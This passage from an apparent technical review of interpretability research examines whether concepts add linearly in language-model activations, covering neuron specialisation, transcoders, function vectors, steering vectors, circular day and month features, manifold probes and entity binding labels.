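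The researchers call a neuron specialised if its weight vector lies close to the plane spanned by one cluster's μ꜀ and v꜀, with a cosine of at least 0.9. In the gated networks (ReGLU and SwiGLU), both of the neuron's weight vectors must meet this threshold for the same cluster. The table gives the share of active neurons that specialised, and the share of those that got more than half their activation energy (mean squared activation) from their own cluster.

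| Activation function | 25 clusters: specialised | More than half from own cluster | 50 clusters: specialised | More than half from own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% | 22.2% | 99.5% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% | 65.4% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% | 75.3% | 99.2% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% | 39.9% | 68.9% |

With randomly oriented weights, practically no neuron qualified as specialised. The centres and directions were all perpendicular with 25 clusters, but with 50 they had to overlap because the space had only 40 dimensions. Specialisation persisted despite this overlap.

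Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that neurons specialise. The network is a ReLU network without biases, the clusters' centres and directions are all perpendicular, every cluster uses the same cubic rule, and training follows the exact gradient over unlimited data from very small initial weights. For almost every random start, each neuron aligns with a single cluster's plane early in training, arbitrarily closely if the initial weights are small enough. The neuron's initial direction alone determines which cluster it aligns with, and all K clusters are equally likely. With at least K ln(K/η) neurons, every cluster gets at least one with probability 1 − η. For 25 clusters and a 1% chance of failure, this is 196 neurons.

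The proof shows that each neuron initially learns as if the others were absent. Its direction changes to increase its correlation with the target, and the only stable maxima of that correlation lie in the plane of a single cluster. A direction that mixes several clusters can be an equilibrium, but even a slight disturbance moves it towards one of them.

The theorem concerns the direction of the weights, and the researchers say that selective firing is a separate property, which they only measure. In the theorem's setting, the clusters overlap heavily. With 25 clusters, even a perfectly aligned neuron would get less than 14% of its activation energy from its own cluster, because random variation activates it on the others too. The selective neurons in the table come from experiments with well-separated clusters.

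For claim (d), this work provides a mechanism by which similar inputs come to activate the same neurons. It doesn't support additivity, because each input belongs to exactly one cluster, so clusters never occur together. If "French legal text" formed its own cluster, this mechanism could give it its own neurons, as in the layer with one neuron per pair of concepts.

### A few hundred neurons for one behaviour

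Language models also contain small groups of neurons that matter for one grammatical property across many sentences. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They estimated each neuron's effect on the choice of verb from 300 pairs of sentences and called the neurons with the largest effects a circuit. To test the circuit on 40 new pairs, they held every neuron outside it at its average activation and checked whether the model preferred the right verb as strongly as before. They also tested the model with only the circuit's neurons held at their averages.

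About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Autoencoders did better in earlier comparisons partly because they were compared with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which need circuits about 100 times as large as the hidden neurons do. A less noisy way of estimating effects closed the remaining gap between autoencoders and neurons.

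Since the circuit worked on new sentences, the model must use many of the same neurons for different plural subjects. However, the sentences follow fixed templates, which makes their vectors similar in other ways. Holding the remaining neurons at their averages also preserves whatever the sentences all share. So the 200 neurons are the ones that distinguish singular from plural, and thousands of others may be active. The result is therefore consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that a layer's ten largest activations preserve only a small part of its output.

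### Learned features that are single neurons

Researchers often replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input with only a few hidden units active at a time. They treat the hidden units as features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the original Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

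Many features closely match a neuron. They read from and write to similar directions to the neuron's, with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 for both. These "neuron features" make up a minority of each dictionary but often account for half or more of all feature activations in late layers. They are much rarer in early layers.

A neuron's activation also predicts when its matching feature fires, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. AUC is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on a random token where it doesn't. The match is still looser than it looks. At an AUC of 0.977, an average of 2.3% of the tokens where the feature doesn't fire activate the neuron more than a given token where it does. If the feature fires on one token in a thousand, that 2.3% outnumbers all the tokens where it fires by about 23 to 1. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the features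 typically fired a third as often as their neurons.

Selectivity depends on activation strength. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well one can tell a unit's activating texts from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably worse over the full range. Their weaker activations fall into several groups, each with its own coherent theme. The converse of claim (d) is therefore more accurate for a strongly active neuron than for a weakly active one.

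Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that one can often read a concept from a small number of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended these tests to 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best neurons detected the phrases with an average AUC of 0.988. A neuron can thus respond reliably whenever a given phrase occurs, as claim (d) requires. But the neurons responded even more strongly to other things. The text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, only some of which are used for each token, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%.

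A group of neurons can be more specific than its members. When prompted to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons in layer 22 that each respond to several concepts, but no neuron dedicated to red. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shafran and colleagues look for this kind of feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the example as preliminary.

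They are sceptical about most other features that don't match a neuron. When they trained two 32,000-feature transcoders from different random seeds, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 appeared in both, and 48% of those were neuron features. The features that didn't match neurons also contributed little to describing how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

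Training choices affect these proportions. In a transcoder with 256,000 features, 11% of the features had a reading direction with a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron when they started at random, compared with 92% when they started near neurons. Both versions reached the same loss, so the close match to neurons partly results from how researchers train the dictionary.

### Selective neurons in larger models

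Another way to identify meaningful neurons is to look for ones that recur in independently trained models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same 10 million tokens through pairs of language models and matched two neurons if each was the other model's neuron most correlated with its counterpart. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had up to 30 billion parameters. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number of matches didn't grow systematically with network size.

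In larger trained models, the matched neurons became more selective, while the others remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition between features for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features each have a nearly dedicated neuron, which makes them recognisable in other models, while less useful features share neurons in ways that differ from model to model.

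The number of matched neurons grew with the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Over the range studied, from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, the number of matches would rise 7- to 15-fold, but their share of all neurons would fall to between a seventh and a third of its initial value. Larger models therefore have more neurons that one can plausibly interpret individually, but these make up a shrinking minority of the total.

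## Adding task and concept vectors together

Dictionary learning and factorization fit sums to vectors that a model has already produced. An experimenter can also add the vectors for separate concepts or tasks, insert the result into a model and see what the model writes. If concepts combine by addition, the vector for "French" should turn any English text into French without changing anything that can vary independently of the language.

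### What a concept vector should change

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, make this precise for the last step of a language model. Let λ be the final vector of a text and γ(y) the word vector of y, which is its row in the model's final matrix. The log odds between two words are the difference between their scores:

log [p(y₁) / p(y₀)] = λ · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

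"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" calls two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't make both switches at once.

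A concept has a linear representation among the words if the difference within each pair, such as queen − king and reine − roi, points in the same direction. The differences may vary in length. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), which studies image models, treats this as a separate notion from additivity, which requires the same vector every time. But if two separable concepts both have exact directions, addition follows. One can group the interaction term of the four words in two ways:

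I = (reine − roi) − (queen − king) = (reine − queen) − (roi − king)

The first grouping is a multiple of the gender direction, and the second is a multiple of the language direction. Only the zero vector lies along both, so I = 0. Real word vectors share directions only approximately, so this argument supports approximate addition at best.

The vector to add to a text is usually not the difference between the words. Suppose the word vectors are

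king = (0, 0), queen = (2, 0), roi = (1, 1), reine = (3, 1)

Adding (1, 0) to λ, along the gender difference, raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 2. It also raises the log odds of "roi" against "king" by 1, which makes French text more likely. Adding (1, −1) raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" and "reine" against "roi" by 2 each, and doesn't affect the choice between "king" and "roi". Park and colleagues prove that, in general, the right vector to add for a concept has a positive dot product with that concept's word direction and a zero dot product with the direction of every separable concept.

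To find such vectors, they replace the ordinary dot product with a different inner product. The ordinary one is arbitrary here, because multiplying all word vectors by an invertible matrix A, and all text vectors by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every probability unchanged. Training therefore can't determine the angles between word directions. Park and colleagues ask for an inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular, which they call a causal inner product, and they use

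⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. This form rests on the assumption that learning the language of a randomly chosen vocabulary word reveals nothing about its gender. Even then, many inner products qualify, and they choose this one for its simplicity.

In the four-word example, the inverse covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). It maps the gender difference (2, 0) to (2, −2), which points in the same direction as the vector (1, −1) above. So the formula converts a difference between words into a steering vector. This is useful because pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find.

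Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B, using 27 binary concepts that range from changes of meaning to changes of word form. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) later reused these concepts. Park and colleagues report shared directions for a variety of concepts, and say that vectors built from the word pairs work both as probes and for steering. The method only covers concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept it misses.

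The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions reported in this work appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. This is plausible because rescaling by the covariance spreads the vocabulary evenly over all directions, and two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. Perpendicularity is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

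*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Additivity is less sensitive to this choice than perpendicularity is. An interaction term of zero stays zero after any invertible linear map or constant shift. Only the relative size of a nonzero term depends on how one measures length.

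### Vectors that carry a task

A prompt can teach a model a task by example. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the model should answer "slow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the model that carries the task. They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for the task. Then they gave the model prompts with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. In GPT-J, they kept the 10 heads, out of 448, whose replacement did most to restore the right answer across tasks. The task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs.

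Adding this vector at layer 9 of GPT-J's 28 layers raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. With the prompt 'The word "x", means', adding the antonym vector raised the share of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) extracts function vectors with a different method that does not use the shuffled prompts, so the vectors do not depend on one search procedure.

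The vector for capitals that Merullo and colleagues inserted in late layers could supply only the category of the answer. A function vector does more than supply a category. Adding it in late layers has little effect, which Todd and colleagues take as a sign that it triggers nonlinear computation in the layers that follow. The antonym vector cannot be a fixed offset between words. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would return the original word, so 2v would have to be zero.

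To test composition, Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item. From these they computed a vector for giving the capital of the last item:

Last-Capital* = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

They did the same for seven other tasks, always combining a choice of item with a change to it. The table gives the accuracy in GPT-J of a prompt with ten examples, of the vector extracted from such prompts, and of the composed vector:

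| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Present to past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Capitalize first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |

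The composed vector matched or beat the extracted one on every task except translation, and on three tasks it also beat the prompt with ten examples. Todd and colleagues conclude that only some function vectors compose. They suggest that composition works because selecting a word and transforming it rely on complementary mechanisms.

The same numbers are evidence against exact additivity. The composed vector equals the extracted vector, which the model itself forms, minus the interaction term of the four tasks. If that term were zero, the two vectors would be identical and score the same. On capitals, the composed vector scored 60% and the extracted vector 15%, a gap too large to be explained by noise in the averages.

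One possible reason is that the model's own vector for the task is poor, because the model often fails to work out the task from the lists (it scored 32% with ten examples). This can't explain the result for past tenses, where ten examples gave 89% but the extracted vector gave only 18%. Much of what the model uses for that task must lie outside the ten heads. The length of the interaction term would be more informative than accuracy, and one can calculate it from the four vectors without steering.

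### Sums over the examples in one prompt

A function vector averages over many prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how the examples within a single prompt combine. They worked with six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models and ten tasks. For each prompt they took the summed output v of the function-vector heads at the last token. They then reran the prompt n times, each time masking attention so that the last token could see only one example and the question, which gave a vector vᵢ for each example. Finally, they fitted

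v ≈ Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

with the same weights w₁ to wₙ for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, with prompts of a few examples, the average cosine between the real and the fitted vector was at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance.

An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads, so an additive result might seem automatic. For a single head, much of it is. Let zᵢ be the head's attention to example i before normalisation and oᵢ the average of what it reads there, with z₀ and o₀ for the question and Z for the total attention. If masking changes none of these quantities, then

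v = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ − (n − 1)(z₀/Z)o₀, with wᵢ = (zᵢ + z₀)/Z

When the question gets little attention, v is therefore very nearly a weighted sum of the vᵢ, whatever the head has learned. Wang and colleagues accept that the output is linear once the attention weights are fixed, but reply that the weights depend on the prompt and that removing examples can change them throughout the network. The empirical finding is that one set of weights works for many prompts and for all the heads together.

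They compared the fit with two baselines. In one, they scrambled the coordinates of the single-example vectors and flipped random signs, which reduced the fit to almost nothing. Any vectors related to the target would beat this baseline. In the other, they paired each prompt with single-example vectors from a different prompt. The cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and the explained variance 70% to 80%. Most of the fit therefore comes from what prompts have in common, such as the task itself. Vectors from the prompt's own examples explain roughly half of the variance that the mismatched vectors leave unexplained.

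An example's contribution also depends on the other examples in the prompt. In one task, a pair such as "let: let" could be an example of either putting a verb in the past tense or copying it, whereas "make: made" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues put unambiguous pairs second and fourth in prompts of five. When the examples could not attend to one another, the weights were 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.35. In the intact model they were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01, so the unambiguous pairs had the largest weights. One weight per position can capture this preference only because the unambiguous pairs were always second and fourth.

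A preliminary check used prompts with 20 examples. Wang and colleagues also inserted the fitted vectors into prompts without examples and compared the accuracy with that of the real vectors. A ratio of 1 means that the two worked equally well. "Isolated" means that examples could not attend to one another:

| Model and task | Variance explained, intact | Variance explained, isolated | Accuracy ratio, intact | Accuracy ratio, isolated |
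|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, capitals | 84% | 73% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ambiguous past tense | 76% | 90% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B, capitals | 69% | 83% | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ambiguous past tense | 81% | 83% | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The fit is looser than it was with short prompts, and some of these values are no better than the mismatched baseline was there. The fitted vectors still work. For capitals in Gemma 2 9B, the fitted vector leaves 31% of the variance unexplained but produces slightly more correct answers than the real one. These accuracies are the best found across a range of layers and strengths, so the test is lenient.

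All the examples in a prompt demonstrate the same task, so adding them resembles averaging several measurements of one quantity. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how different properties combine.

### Word analogies described in words

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, revisited king − man + woman using activations from modern language models. A natural language autoencoder consists of one model trained to turn an activation vector into a short written description and another trained to rebuild the vector from that description. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used existing autoencoders for four language models, with each autoencoder trained on a single layer.

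They took 573 word pairs from the test set of Mikolov and colleagues and formed 30,176 analogies, about 60% of which concern capitals or American cities. They ran each word through the model on its own in a fixed prompt, recorded the activations and computed

h(word 2) + h(word 3) − h(word 1)

The autoencoder described each result four times. A description counted as correct if it contained the fourth word of the analogy. The table shows the percentage of correct descriptions for activations from the word itself and from three later tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn:

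| Model | The word | Turn marker | Role name | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.5 | 73.5 | 0.6 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.5 | 84.3 | 0.7 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.7 | 92.9 | 0.1 | 87.2 |

At the word's own position, the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word but mentioned word 2 in 27% to 34% of cases and word 3 in 45% to 78%. The failures at the role name are weak evidence about addition, because the descriptions there mentioned hardly any of the four words.

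Some answers might come from association alone, since a description of "Baghdad" may well mention Iraq. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only analogies where descriptions of word 3 alone never contained the answer. The composed vectors still succeeded in 77% to 82% of cases at the word's position. At the turn marker, the rate for Gemma 3 12B fell from 73.5% to 39.8%, so association explains more of its success there.

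These rates are not comparable with those of the original analogy test, which accepts only the nearest word, because a description can name several words, including both word 3 and the right answer. The autoencoder is also a language model and may complete the analogy itself. Given a vector that combines "Baghdad" with the idea of a country, it could write "Iraq" even if the vector is far from the real one for "Iraq". Describing h(word 2) + h(word 3) without the subtraction would help test whether this happens. The distance between the composed vector and the real vector for word 4, which is the length of the interaction term, would measure additivity directly.

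### Steering with more than one vector

Whether two steering vectors work together depends first on how well each works alone. Bhattarai and Alhanai studied single vectors on 38 data sets about personas, truthfulness and safety (*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, 2026). They built each vector from the difference in means between desired and undesired answers. They measured steerability by how steeply the model's preference for the desired answer rose as they increased the vector's strength.

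Steerability varied widely and was highest where the two groups of activations were far apart relative to the spread within each group. Across six models, this ratio of distance to spread had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations by adding known feature directions. In these activations, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other active features and none with the largest overlap between directions. They caution that these are correlations, but the results suggest that steering often fails because the estimated vector is wrong.

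Such errors complicate any experiment with two vectors. Suppose the true directions for "polite" and "French" are f₁ and f₂, but the estimates are f₁ − 0.3f₂ and f₂ − 0.3f₁. Their sum is 0.7f₁ + 0.7f₂, so the vectors seem to partly cancel even though the model combines the two concepts by perfect addition. If the errors had the opposite sign, the vectors would seem to reinforce each other. Researchers should therefore compare the joint effect with the sum of the effects measured for each vector alone, including side effects on the other concept, which account for the whole shortfall in this example.

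If steering with the sum of two vectors garbles the text, the cause may be the sum's greater length rather than a conflict between the concepts. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.41 times as long as either one. As a separate control, steering with one vector at 1.41 times the strength would help distinguish these explanations.

The layer where the vectors are added also matters. The formula for log odds implies that the effects of two vectors added to the final vector λ always sum exactly, even in an untrained model. An interaction can appear only if the vectors are added earlier, so that later layers process both. Todd and colleagues added their composed vectors at an earlier layer, but a single accuracy for the combined task does not distinguish choosing the wrong item from transforming it wrongly.

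### A working sum that the model never forms

Steering can succeed perfectly in a model whose concepts do not add. Suppose a layer uses a local code for language and topic, like the one for coloured shapes:

- French legal text: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- French sports text: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- English legal text: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- English sports text: (0, 0, 0, 1)

As with the shapes, the interaction term is not zero. Suppose also that the next layer computes a language score, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, which is positive for French, and a topic score, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, which is positive for legal text. The average French vector minus the average English one is (½, ½, −½, −½). Adding this to the vector for English legal text gives (½, ½, ½, −½). The language score changes from −1 to 1 and the topic score stays at 1, as they would if language and topic were separate vectors.

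But the model represents French legal text as (1, 0, 0, 0), and no text produces (½, ½, ½, −½). Steering works because the next layer's weighted sums give the same two scores for both vectors. Steering tests how later layers respond to a vector supplied by an experimenter, while the interaction term tests which vectors the model produces from text. Steering can also fail even when two concepts add exactly in a layer, either because the estimated vector is inaccurate or because later layers don't use that direction.

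## Circles, bindings and regions that a sum of single directions misses

Steering and dictionary learning usually give each concept one direction, and the distance along it indicates how strongly the concept is present. Concept additivity is a weaker claim because it allows the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" to be related in any way, as long as each stays the same whatever else the text expresses. Some findings that researchers present as evidence against linear representations are therefore compatible with additivity.

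### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Such features might explain part of the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. They call a feature reducible if some rotation of its space splits it into two parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like separate directions for different breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other (their squares sum to a constant) and both are nonzero at almost every point.

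To find such features automatically, Engels and colleagues clustered the directions in sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. The sparsity penalty favours representing a circle with many directions spaced around it, because the two axes of its plane, though enough to describe every point, would both have to be active almost all the time. Neighbouring directions have a high cosine similarity, so clustering can group them. The researchers then rebuilt each activation from one cluster alone and plotted its principal components, the directions along which the rebuilt vectors vary most.

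Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 small, three showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circle usually appears in the second and third components. The first component reflects the feature's intensity, which sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

The weekday points only roughly form a circle. One narrow band across their plane contains 47.5% of them. If the seven days were equally common and lay at the corners of a regular heptagon, such a band could contain at most two days, or 29% of the points. The three clusters still ranked 9th, 15th and 28th of the 1,000 on a combined score of how poorly they split. Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. Models may have few such features, or the method may miss those with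 more than two dimensions.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

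To intervene, the researchers reduced the activations on the day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)) for day number α. They moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Llama and Mistral, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire vector with the other day's. It usually worked better than replacing all five components, probably because the five-component replacement left traces of the old day in the rest of the vector. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

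The plane from the autoencoder clusters worked almost as well. In layer 8 of Mistral, the original answer was on average 2.01 points below the new one, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When the researchers reused both planes in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. The circle therefore does not come only from fitting a probe to the test prompts.

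All of this is compatible with concept additivity. A day's position on the circle is a vector in a plane, and a model can add it to vectors for the language or the topic as easily as it could add a vector along a line. The circles are evidence only against the idea that every concept is one direction. Engels and colleagues accept this in a footnote, where they describe their features as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace is not a line.

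Answering the questions, however, requires more than addition. One month from January and seven months from July are both February, while seven months from January and one month from July are both August. Additive scores can't get all four right, for the same reason that they can't pick out cases where exactly one of two properties is present. The 144 questions divide into 36 such sets of four, so a model with additive scores could answer at most 108 correctly. Llama answered 143 correctly and Mistral 125, so their layers must produce an interaction between month and duration before the answer, even if the month's representation is simply added to everything else on its own token.

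### Circles and weekday neurons

The factorization of GPT-2's MLP activations found neurons shared by all seven days and others exclusive to one day. This is compatible with a circle. The vector for day d could be

s + c_d + r_d

where s is common to all days, c_d is a point on a circle and r_d is whatever is peculiar to that day. The shared neurons could supply s, and combinations of the others could supply the rest.

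The exclusive neurons mainly distinguish each day from all the others and do not trace a circle by themselves. On a regular circle, the cosine between two days is 0.62 for neighbours, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. If Monday's exclusive neurons followed this pattern, amplifying them would raise the scores of Tuesday and Sunday and lower those of Thursday and Friday the most. In the experiment on GPT-2 Large, amplifying a day's exclusive neurons raised its own score by 2.3 on average, but it lowered its neighbours' scores by 1.2 and the scores of days two and three apart by 1.8 each.

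The selection of neurons may have hidden the circle. Neurons shared by Monday and Tuesday but not Thursday would place the first two days close together. Such neurons are neither exclusive to one day nor common to all seven, so the experiment did not amplify them.

### A subspace for each concept

If a concept can fill a plane or trace a curve, the additive premise needs a definition that doesn't mention directions. Engels and colleagues propose that a model's vector is a sum of many sparse, low-dimensional features, each in its own nearly perpendicular subspace. A more general version comes from Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. He uses "superposition" for additive combination and defines it as

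x = φ₁(z₁) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η(ξ)

Here z₁ might be a year and z₂ a language. The function φᵢ assigns a vector to each value of concept i, and η(ξ) covers everything else in the text. The vectors for one concept lie in a subspace, where they may form a line, a circle or a more complicated curve. If the year and the language change but the rest of the text stays fixed, all the terms cancel, so the interaction term is zero. The definition is therefore exactly concept additivity, without the assumption of one direction per concept.

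Modell also provides a method for estimating φ for one concept. Most probes try to predict a fixed quantity, such as the year, from an activation. His Manifold Probe searches for the functions of the year that are easiest to predict. It chooses f, w and b to minimise the average of

(f(z) − w · x − b)²

where f must have mean zero and variance one, so that it can't simply be constant. It then finds further functions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Finally, a regression of the activations on each function fₖ gives a direction uₖ, and the estimate is φ(z) = Σₖ uₖfₖ(z).

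He applied the probe to Llama 2 7B with the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. In layer 16, the easiest function to predict was close to the release year. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, each of the top five roughly picked out a different decade, and the activations explained 34% to 44% of their variance on new works. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the rotated functions picked out individual states.

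Modell also steered the model along the curve by adding 100 · φ(z) to the activation on a title's last token, and measured how often the model then gave a release year within two years of the target. The effect peaked in layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, fell sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20. The model therefore uses the information along the curve, though success also varied considerably with the target year.

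These results don't test additivity, because Modell assumes it, along with the year being independent of everything else in the text. Under these assumptions, the average activation for each year traces φ, apart from a constant shift. But one can average activations by year even if concepts don't add, just as a probe can read colour from the local code for coloured shapes. The independence assumption is also doubtful here. If films made up a larger share of recent works than of old ones, part of the estimated curve would reflect the difference between films and books. A direct test would fit the curve separately for songs, films and books. If year and medium add, the three curves should differ only by a constant shift.

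### Which colour belongs to which shape

A more serious problem arises when a text describes several objects. A red square next to a blue circle has the same four properties as a blue square next to a red circle. With one neuron each for red, blue, circle and square, both scenes add up to (1, 1, 1, 1):

(1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 1, 0)

Psychologists call the task of keeping track of which properties belong together the binding problem, and it has a direct connection with the interaction term. Suppose that a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors. The scene with the red circle and blue square, minus the scene with the red square and blue circle, is then

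x(red circle) − x(red square) − x(blue circle) + x(blue square)

This is the interaction term for colour and shape. If colour and shape add within each object, this term is zero and the two scenes have identical vectors, however many dimensions the vectors have. Unlike the circles, this is a real limit on concept additivity, because a single vector that sums over objects and over each object's properties can't record which properties go together.

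Wattenberg and Viégas discuss several remedies in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. The simplest multiplies the two objects' vectors x and y by different matrices before adding them:

r = Ax + By

The vector for red is now A·red in one object and B·red in the other, so exchanging the colours changes r. The result is still a sum, but of features such as "red in the first object", so dictionary learning would find two directions for red. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features and warn that they could mislead steering. If an attention layer adds A times the previous token's vector to each token, a probe for toxic text trained on harmless final words might learn Av, the direction for toxicity in the previous word. Subtracting Av will do little to change the model's output if the model relies more on v, the direction for toxicity in the current word.

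Another remedy uses the outer product, a table of every entry of x multiplied by every entry of y. If red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), circle is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), the table has one entry for each of the four coloured shapes, as in the local code. It distinguishes the two scenes, but a coloured shape is no longer represented by the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The table also has n² entries for vectors with n entries, so most proposals of this kind compress it. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence on whether trained networks use such codes, with largely negative results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and some positive signs in recurrent networks.

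A transformer keeps a vector for every token, so it can also leave the objects on separate tokens and mark which ones belong together. It can write the position of one token into the vector of another, like a pointer in a computer program, or add the same label to both vectors.

### Labels that models add to tokens

The best evidence for labels comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They gave models short texts that place Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They hypothesised that the model adds one label vector to "Alice" and "France" and another to "Bob" and "Thailand", then answers by looking for the country whose label matches the person's. The activation for country a in pair k would then be

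f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) depends only on the country and b(k) only on the pair. There is a similar formula for people, with its own label vectors.

If this is correct, the difference b(1) − b(0) is the same for every country. Feng and Steinhardt estimated it from 500 samples, as the average activation of countries in the second pair minus the average in the first. They added the difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the labels. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still gave the answer that matched the original text:

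| Labels exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

With two possible answers, a model choosing at random would score about 50%, so scores near zero mean that the model consistently associated each person with the other country. Exchanging both sets of labels restored the original pairs, as the hypothesis predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and accuracy was at least 97% in every condition.

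The labels also work across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, label differences taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy and those from a task about fruit gave 80%, compared with 88% for differences from the country task itself and 33% for guessing. Differences from short biographies gave only 47%. Across the Pythia and LLaMA families, the interventions worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model uses a different mechanism instead of these labels.

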